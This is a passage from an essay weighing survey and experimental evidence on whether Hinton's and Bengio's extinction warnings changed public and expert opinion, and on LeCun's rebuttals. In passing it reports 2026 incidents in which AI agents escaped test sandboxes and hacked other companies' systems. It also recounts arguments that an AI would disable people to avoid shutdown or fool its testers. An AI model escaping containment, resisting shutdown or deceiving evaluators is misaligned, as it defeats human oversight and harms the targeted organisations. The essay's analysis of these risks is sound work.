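The figure rose by 3 points between April 2023 and April 2024, and with samples of this size a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. If the two scientists had greatly changed what the public believed, the rise should have been much larger. The figure had risen by 5 points in the four months before April 2023, when millions of people were trying ChatGPT, and it rose by 10 in the months before the summer of 2026. The Observatory suspects that faster progress and news of misbehaving AI caused the latest rise.

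These figures are rough. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and the Observatory admits that some of them did not answer seriously. A person can also become more worried about AI without ranking it among the top three threats. But the same method detected a large change in 2026, so it should also have detected one in 2023 if there had been one, and it did not.

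Internet searches followed a similar pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used Google's data to track worldwide searches for "AI extinction". Searches peaked when the CAIS statement came out, then fell to a very low level, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them.

### Whom people trust on AI safety

People say they trust scientists like Hinton and Bengio. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults and asked whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers were among the top choices, along with international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey and had an interest in the answers, since it released its call to ban superintelligence a few weeks after the interviews.

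This fits the credibility explanation only loosely. The pollsters asked about types of people, not individuals, and LeCun is a university researcher too. One in five adults trusted nobody. That share rose to 30 percent among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, so some of the most worried Americans cannot have been relying on an expert they trusted. People who knew least about what AI can do should depend most on credentials, since they are least able to judge the arguments. Yet they trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers and company staff about equally, even though company staff have a product to sell.

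To find out whether trusted people change minds, experiments are better than polls about trust, because people can trust an expert without taking the expert's advice.

### Experiments on the warning itself

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments on extinction warnings, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The three experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential risk, AI's benefits, or present harms such as bias and misinformation. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

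People who read about existential risk rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. People still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

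Warnings about extinction therefore seem to raise concern a little, at least right after people read them. Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent sign that these warnings made people care less about present harms. This is evidence against the common criticism that the 2023 coverage distracted the public, but it doesn't show whether the coverage distracted reporters or governments. The researchers did not vary who gave the warning, so the experiments don't show whether a famous name would have increased the effect.

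AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a smaller test of arguments for AI risk, including an appeal to experts. The group's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments, such as that AI will behave like a second, more capable species, or that it will help people build catastrophic weapons. The group tested them on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest of which had 500 participants. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read one argument, and estimated again.

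In the main poll, 65 percent of people gave the same estimate twice, 20 percent raised theirs and 15 percent lowered theirs. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive argument, and people who read it tended to lower their estimates.

That result may still fit the credibility explanation. Participants read that the people best placed to judge, including AI researchers and forecasters, frequently put the chance of such a disaster at about 0.4 to 5 percent. The median participant had started at 11 percent, so a typical participant who trusted the experts had good reason to worry less.

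The same thing could happen with a warning from Hinton. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported. That is alarming to a reader who had put the risk at 1 percent but reassuring to one who had put it at 25 percent. An experimenter who averaged their responses might conclude that Hinton had no influence when he had influenced both.

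The AI Impacts test was casual, as its organisers admit. The main poll had only about 45 people per argument, too few to rank the arguments reliably. As a control, the organisers included a claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music, which is no reason to expect extinction. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. When the organisers listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change theirs. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that a sceptic's reply could cancel out a warning, as LeCun's replies may have done in 2023.

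Trippenbach and colleagues asked instead what would make people act. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn at random from a pool of 18. From each set, people chose the message that would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

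This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last and still be persuasive. People may believe that AI could kill everyone and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children's schools. The result is a reason to doubt that the 2023 warnings started a popular movement, but it does not show that people disbelieved them. Within the themes of jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than those that appealed to consensus, so telling people that others agree may be a weak way to persuade them.

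The study with the weakest design produced the most impressive figure. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both challenging his case and drawing it out, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares matched the survey answers of 89 people from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

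The 20-point rise in the median comes partly from how the survey worked. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. The speaker also helped to analyse the results, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

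However, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. If an hour with Soares really did persuade these newcomers, a speaker without a Turing Award like Hinton's or Bengio's can be persuasive when he has time to make an argument and answer objections.

### Experiments on the speaker

The Existential Risk Observatory has done the most to compare speakers, though none of its comparisons isolates the speaker's effect. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by the Observatory's Alexia Georgiadis in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each read or watched one of ten media items about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. One item was a video of Musk's warnings, and two were reports about Hawking's.

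A CNN clip about Hawking did particularly well. In a comment on the summary, Geoffrey Miller suggested that this might be because people saw Hawking as a genius and did not find him politically divisive. Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, noted that a CNBC article about Hawking did no better than the other items, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Kraus has the better argument, because if Hawking's name had made the clip persuasive, it should have helped the article too, unless a scientist's fame matters only on video.

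In April 2023, just before Hinton's resignation became news, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Its *AI x-risk in the news* reports that after an Economist item, 52 percent of people ranked AI higher as a threat or mentioned it for the first time. The figure was 48 percent for items from CNN and CNBC and for a Time article by Yudkowsky, but about 30 percent for two Fox News items. More people trusted the first four outlets than trusted Fox. The Observatory adds that the CNN, CNBC and Time items featured well-known people or professors, which may have helped.

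But Time published two of the articles, and they had very different effects. The one by Yudkowsky, who has no university post, raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, more than any other item. The other, by the Observatory's Otto Barten and the computer science professor Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. If anything, this is evidence against professors being more persuasive. But with 50 people per item, a few unusual answers could account for much of the gap, and the two articles made different arguments.

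Campaigners have drawn firmer conclusions than this evidence allows. In a comment under the forum post *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, someone involved in the research wrote that a leading AI professor on a trusted channel seemed to persuade best, and advised getting Hinton, Bengio and Russell into the biggest media possible. The advice may well be right, but the studies did not hold the message constant while changing the speaker, so they can't show whether the professor's standing or the quality of what the professor said made the difference.

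A test in the summer of 2026 did use named insiders. The research firm Engagious played messages to separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a July script that told people to take catastrophic risks seriously because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

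By August much more was publicly known about how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced Musk, Altman and Amodei in its script with that story, which persuaded people much better. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and it gives no numbers. The three executives also sell AI, so conservatives might have listened more to a retired professor. Still, the result fits the Observatory's surveys, in which awareness rose faster after AI systems misbehaved than after famous scientists warned that AI systems might.

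The best experiment on the source of a message about AI concerned the environment rather than extinction. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text about AI saving energy or using it, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and a Canadian government research council supported the work.

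Negative texts lowered the rating by 28.4 points when they came from a scientist and by 30.4 when they came from a journalist. Positive texts raised it by 20.4 points when they came from a scientist and by 20.7 when they came from a journalist. The rating therefore depended heavily on the content and hardly at all on the source. The source mattered for only one of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, which was whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

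This is the strongest evidence so far that the public cares more about what a warning says than who gives it, but it has two weaknesses as a test of Hinton's influence. The scientist was an ordinary researcher, not a famous inventor of the technology. And the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers in both groups could have been trusting scientists.

### The experiment nobody has run

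As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have shown people the same warning about AI while randomly varying whether it was credited to Hinton, LeCun, Musk or an unnamed researcher. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a similar one on ordinary policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student-athletes. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages and varied only what they said about the author. Readers who were told that an AI had written a message found it no less persuasive.

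Researchers could test whether the source of an AI risk warning matters by writing one of about 150 words that explains why people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves. One group would be told that Hinton wrote it, and three others that LeCun, Musk or "an AI researcher" did. A fifth group would read nothing about AI. Each name would need a line of biography, because many people have never heard of Hinton or LeCun, and the lines for those two laureates should be identical except for the name. The warning should not include a probability, which might reassure some readers, as the AI Impacts argument did. All five groups would then estimate the chance of extinction this century and say how much priority governments should give it. The researchers should ask again a month later, since the effect of a source can fade.

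Crediting the warning to LeCun would be an ethical problem, because he does not believe it and the researchers would be lying about him. They would have to tell participants the truth at the end. In a simpler experiment, researchers could credit a real statement by Hinton to him for half the participants and to "an AI researcher" for the rest. Both descriptions are true, so this would require no deception.

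The sample must be large because the effect of a name is probably small. Suppose people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 2.5 points between two groups. The difference is then a tenth of a standard deviation, which statisticians write as *d* = 0.1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs

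n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 1,570 people.

Comparing Hinton with LeCun, Musk and the unnamed researcher requires three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. Correcting for this raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the required sample to about 2,100 people per group, or 10,500 in all, about as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. If the true difference were only 1.3 points, the average change in the AI Impacts test, the experiment would need almost 39,000 people in all.

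| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Hinton and LeCun do equally well, and both beat the unnamed researcher | The prize itself persuades people |
| Hinton beats LeCun | Hinton's fame or reputation adds something to the prize |
| Musk does as well as Hinton | Fame persuades people at least as much as expertise |
| All four versions beat no warning by the same amount | People respond to the argument and ignore the name |
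| No version beats no warning | A short warning does not change minds, whoever gives it |

A few readers would know that LeCun is a sceptic, and a warning from him would strike them as a startling change of mind. The researchers should therefore ask participants at the end what they already knew about each man. Another 2,100 people could read a version saying that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, which would test whether a sacrifice makes a warning more persuasive. Another group of the same size could read Hinton's warning followed by LeCun's real objections, which is closer to what newspaper readers saw in 2023.

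Even this experiment would come too late to measure what happened in 2023. Most Americans have had years to hear that famous scientists are worried about AI, and some people in the group that read no warning would already have changed their minds because of Hinton. For that reason alone, another 150 words under his name might have little further effect. A null result in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence against his influence in 2023 than a null result in April 2023 would have been.

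### Why reporters and officials could differ from the public

Even if the experiment found that Hinton's name made no difference to the public, the credibility explanation could still be right about journalists and officials. The experiment would measure belief, and they can take a risk seriously without believing in it. Hinton's name could persuade an editor to run a story, or help an official justify a meeting, without making either more worried.

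Averages can also hide a warning's effect on influential people. If a laureate's warning convinced only one person in 200, an ordinary survey experiment would not detect the effect. But if that person was a prime minister or the chair of a Senate subcommittee, the warning might lead a government to hold a summit or a hearing.

Officials also did not need public pressure to act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters do not consider an issue important, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens, and voters placed AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Political scientists disagree about how much the public influences policy in general. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 proposal by a communications specialist, contrasts a study by Gilens and Page, which found that economic elites dominate American policy, with a review by Burstein, which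 found that public opinion does affect policy, and more so when people care about the issue. On either view, a few hundred journalists, advisers and politicians could have put extinction risk on the agenda in 2023 while most voters were focused on other issues.

These people may be no more impressed by a prize than anyone else, and they may be less impressed, because they often meet famous people and have staff who can look for the other side of an argument. Researchers could test this by showing working reporters a series of story ideas in which the source, the danger and the news event vary at random, and asking which ones they would pursue. If each reporter judged ten or more ideas, a few hundred reporters would be enough to detect a fairly large preference for a Turing Award winner. Legislative staff could judge meeting requests in the same way.

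## How far other AI researchers agreed

When Hinton gave his warning in May 2023, reporters could already check it against surveys of AI researchers by several teams. The typical researcher gave extinction a small chance, a large minority put it at one in ten or higher, and few named it as their greatest worry. Agreement among experts is one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, so a careful listener should have discounted the warning if nearly all researchers had considered the danger imaginary. The surveys suggest instead that many were already worried, which made the warning easier to believe but also less of a discovery.

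### Surveys before the warnings

In 1973, half a century before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, the prominent AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible. Most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming.

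Müller and Bostrom polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 percent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

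That average is a poor guide to the field's views. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 percent) replied, and two thirds of them had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Respondents from the conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of catastrophe at 24 percent on average, and those from a conference on the philosophy of AI put it at 18 percent. The average was 8 percent among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and 6 percent among 26 members of the Greek AI association.

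Sceptics may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents by email and got three answers. Nothing in those answers suggested that non-respondents expected such machines later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to rule it out.

The most cited authors were the closest thing to Hinton's peers. In December 2014, the month of Hawking's BBC interview, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported their average estimate of the risk as "just 8%" in an article for the World Economic Forum. Muehlhauser considered AI an eventual existential threat, but cautioned that people who build AI systems are not experts in long-term forecasting. An average of 8 percent is far from a dismissal, but a few very worried people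 could have produced it, so it is consistent with the scepticism of most of the AI researchers whom reporters called that month.

Later surveys drew on larger and less personal lists of researchers. In 2016 AI Impacts and others surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2019, and the median answer was 2 percent (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

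The most useful survey for testing the credibility explanation is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, because it closed on 3 August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and before either laureate's public warning. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17 percent). The median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome was again 5 percent, and the mean was 14 percent. About 48 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 25 percent put it at zero. The share who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority had risen from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent.

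So a good part of the field was uneasy while Bengio still thought human-level AI was decades away. These researchers were not following Hinton or Bengio, as the followers in Goldman's example follow their guru, because neither man had yet given a warning. Some may have been following Russell or Bostrom.

### The survey of October 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, after both open letters and Hinton's resignation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they contacted 18,459 people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 each. Of these, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. Bengio is listed among the participants who agreed to be named, but one person could hardly affect the results.

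Each respondent received the question about long-run outcomes and one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question | Replies in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Mean in 2023 | Mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
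| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, their median would be 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's own estimate as 10 to 20 percent, which is two to four times the median but close to the mean. His estimate was not unusual, since at least a quarter of those who answered the first question gave 19 percent or more. He is probably somewhat more pessimistic than this comparison suggests, because his estimate was for extinction within thirty years, while the first question had no deadline and included disempowerment.

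The answers about extinction hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. Only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, so a real rise of three or four points could have gone undetected. But many more people answered the question about long-run outcomes in both years, and the mean chance they gave to an extremely bad result fell from 14 to 9 percent. The share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The 2023 survey covered four additional venues, but researchers who had published in the original two seemed to hold very similar opinions to the rest.

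Researchers did change their minds about timing. In 2022 their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, although it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Hinton and Bengio had also shortened their estimates and concluded that the danger was urgent, but their colleagues did not, on average, become more worried about the outcome. The two men may have persuaded some colleagues while experience with chatbots reassured others, but there is no sign that they persuaded the field as a whole.

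Other AI researchers agreed with Hinton and Bengio more on the need for safety research than on slowing down. In 2023, 70 percent of those surveyed wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But only 35 percent said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27 percent chose the current pace and 38 percent a faster one. Only 5 percent chose "much slower". Bengio therefore had less support among his colleagues for the pause letter he signed than for his view that the risk deserved study.

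### Objections to the surveys

The 2023 survey results produced headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and some researchers objected. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, said he had declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He pointed out that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

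Dietterich is right about the question on long-run outcomes, but the three questions about extinction did not make that assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher. The mean was higher without the assumption (16.2 percent) than with it (9 percent), although extinction by AI should be more likely if such machines exist. Respondents may have given extinction a lower probability when they had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, but their estimates were rough whether or not that explains the difference.

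Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that its questions encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction and did not say how it would happen. But respondents gave higher probabilities when Grace and colleagues did name a cause, the loss of human control. That is illogical, since extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI in general. AI Impacts had noticed the same pattern in 2022 and thought it might be chance, but it appeared again with several times as many respondents. A specific story can make a disaster seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

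Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When they asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116. They also cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible than those graduates, but the difference between estimates of 5 percent and 2 percent still doesn't deserve much weight.

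Other critics worried about who replied to the survey. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she ignores most emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that the people who answer are more junior or keener to be heard, and noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She was partly right about seniority. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not reply, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in industry 61 percent as likely. The survey therefore underrepresents researchers like Hinton, although citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of when machines would outperform people.

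A bigger worry is that people who fear AI might be more willing to answer questions about it. But the invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and just 10 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than people, so committed activists probably did not dominate the sample. On the extreme assumption that everyone who ignored the survey would have put the chance of extinction below 10 percent, the share of all those contacted who put it at 10 percent or more would fall to about 6 percent.

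The audience at Soares's Harvard talk looks like a better example of strong self-selection. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares asked them a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the median answer was ten times the researchers'. However, the wording was slightly different, and they asked it more than two years after the survey.

The survey's funding also drew criticism. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has received money from other supporters of effective altruism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said a growing number of people were reconsidering whether that movement should set the agenda for AI. Katja Grace, who led the survey, told *Scientific American* that this criticism was hard to prevent, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to cause extinction. She thought at least one survey should ask about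 existential risk, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She later suggested in AI Impacts' FAQ that people had underestimated the surveys partly because she and her colleagues had described their methods too briefly.

Her defence is reasonable, and a funder's interest cannot explain why the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell in 2023. Dietterich's doubt that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully is harder to answer, because nobody asked them to justify their numbers. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers would not rule out extinction, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

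### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

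Many respondents knew little about research on AI safety. About 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals, or had heard only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15 percent thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

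The least concerned researchers thus tended to know least about safety research, and Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the link is modest. Knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated had a correlation of −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than reading making them worry. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, and they would naturally be both worried and well read on the subject.

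Field also had respondents each read one of four short passages, including Russell's explanation of why AI might pursue the wrong goals. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the four changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, an explanation from a leading researcher might have changed opinions more, though one passage is a weak test and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

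### What worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London thought that asking for probabilities was a mistake because it conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site, and they analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4 percent of those invited. The 7.6 percent response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey.

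Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent jobs. Existential risk, which 3.4 percent mentioned, was outside the top ten. O'Donovan and colleagues regard this as a corrective to the attention the media and politicians give existential risk. When asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, only 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

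The ranking depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) separately from existential risk, although losing control of AI is what Hinton and Bengio feared. Together the two categories could come to as much as 7.4 percent, slightly more than jobs, but more than nine in ten researchers still named something else. Karanam, the team's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of that larger group.

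This can be reconciled with the AI Impacts surveys, because a researcher could think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. The 2023 respondents show the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them about eleven possible problems, 86 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. The public answered similarly in the Rethink Priorities poll, where far more people thought AI might well wipe out humanity than named it as the most likely cause of extinction.

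Still, the two results are somewhat inconsistent, because a 5 percent chance that everyone dies is far worse than most of the dangers people named. Someone who believed in it might be expected to mention it first. Many researchers probably would not rule out extinction but do not act on their estimate. Hinton and Bengio differed from them more in how seriously they took the risk than in the probability they gave it.

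### A view that already existed

The surveys are consistent with the credibility explanation, but they narrow what the two men's standing could have accomplished. Almost half of the respondents in 2022 already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at one in ten or more, so Hinton and Bengio did not introduce their field to the idea that AI might destroy humanity. Their warnings also did not noticeably increase that concern by October 2023. They could, however, make public a concern that many researchers had expressed in anonymous questionnaires, which is what the organisers of the CAIS statement hoped to do.

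Their warnings also gave reporters someone to interview. But the 2022 survey of 738 mostly unknown researchers was already helping to make extinction a subject for the opinion pages several weeks before Hinton left Google. AI Impacts' list of publications that cited the survey includes the New York Times articles by Klein and Harari from March 2023.

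## How the dissent of LeCun and others was weighed

A quarter of the AI researchers who answered the 2022 survey saw no chance of an extremely bad outcome. The best-known scientist with a similar view, Yann LeCun, holds the same prize as Hinton and Bengio, and for a while he thought they agreed with him. In the spring of 2023 he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that neither man believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable". LeCun had some reason to think this of Bengio, whose post about the letter did not predict extinction. But by the end of May both had signed the CAIS statement, and Hinton later put the chance at 10 to 20 percent.

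### LeCun's case and the replies to it

LeCun explained his reasons at length that June, when Rudyard Griffiths interviewed him before a public debate in Toronto. He accepts that machines will one day be smarter than people, but he thinks people will be able to control them.

First, LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire, he told Griffiths, because evolution made us a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans don't have it. Even among people, he said, the smartest are not usually the ones who want to lead. He argues that engineers would build machines to be subservient, with no wish to dominate.

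Bengio's reply, in his own interview with Griffiths, doesn't depend on any such wish. Like Hinton, he thinks control is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, and he adds self-preservation, since a system has to keep running to achieve anything. Stuart Russell had made a version of this argument to LeCun in an online exchange in 2019, using a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose it earns 1 point for the coffee, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. It can expect 0.99 points if it leaves that person alone and 1 point if it disables them, so a robot with no other goal will disable them. LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

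LeCun's orangutan example is a good reply to anyone who imagines a machine with a human lust for power, but Hinton and Bengio worry about a machine that seeks control as a means to another goal. LeCun's answer to Russell is more relevant, because it makes the dispute about whether engineers can write safeguards that work. Bengio told Griffiths that more than a decade of research suggested it was very hard to make a machine do what we intend.

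LeCun's second argument is that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, lack much of what human-level intelligence requires. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he named four missing abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. A person who sees a glass near the edge of a table can picture what will happen if somebody bumps the table. LeCun calls this mental picture a world model and wants machines to learn one from video. Predicting every pixel of the next moment would be hopeless because most of the detail is unpredictable. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, turns the video into a more abstract representation and predicts that instead.

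Bengio partly agreed with LeCun. He told Griffiths that current systems lacked some ingredients and that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. But many researchers were trying to supply those ingredients, and they might succeed in a few years or a few decades. He would worry even if it took 20 years, because people had done so little about climate change in several decades. LeCun's second argument is therefore a reason to expect the danger later, but not to expect it to be smaller. If LeCun's own design works, the machines that worry Bengio will arrive sooner.

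Third, LeCun says nobody has to build an unsafe machine. Taylor quotes him telling reporters in Paris that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He told Griffiths that engineers in the 1950s seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, mentioning Project Orion, but gave them up as too dangerous.

Orion is an awkward example of engineers deciding for themselves to stop. Its engineers wanted to propel a spacecraft by exploding nuclear bombs behind it, and the project ended partly because a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. That treaty is closer to the international rules Bengio wants. LeCun also told Griffiths that language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and that people would abandon them, but companies have kept building larger ones. He could reply that these models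 are still too limited for the flaw to matter much, so nobody has yet faced the choice he describes. Hinton and Bengio expect competition between companies to make people choose badly when they do face it.

Bengio also thinks some people will misuse AI on purpose. LeCun replies that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He points out that social networks already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. This argument holds when defence is about as easy as attack, but someone who releases a new virus may need far fewer resources than the people trying to stop it.

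Finally, LeCun expects safety to improve with engineering, as it did with jet engines. He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In his view, engineers would start with machines much less intelligent than people, run them inside a closed "sandbox" on a computer, switch them off if they misbehaved, and improve them gradually.

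Aircraft became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators found metal fatigue and engineers changed how they designed fuselages. Learning this way requires failures that people can notice and survive. LeCun thinks gradual progress in AI will provide them, because small failures will come before large ones. Bengio is less confident, because an AI might need to please or fool people to reach its goal, and such a system could do well in tests.

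In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked other companies' systems, which gave both sides actual failures to point to. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes. He is probably right, and people discovered the incidents before anything worse happened, which fits his gradualist view. But his safety plan depends on sandboxes, and if leading companies could not contain systems that he considers far from human intelligence, there is less reason to trust sandboxes to contain later ones. Bengio saw the same incidents as a warning, and in November he was still speaking of "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

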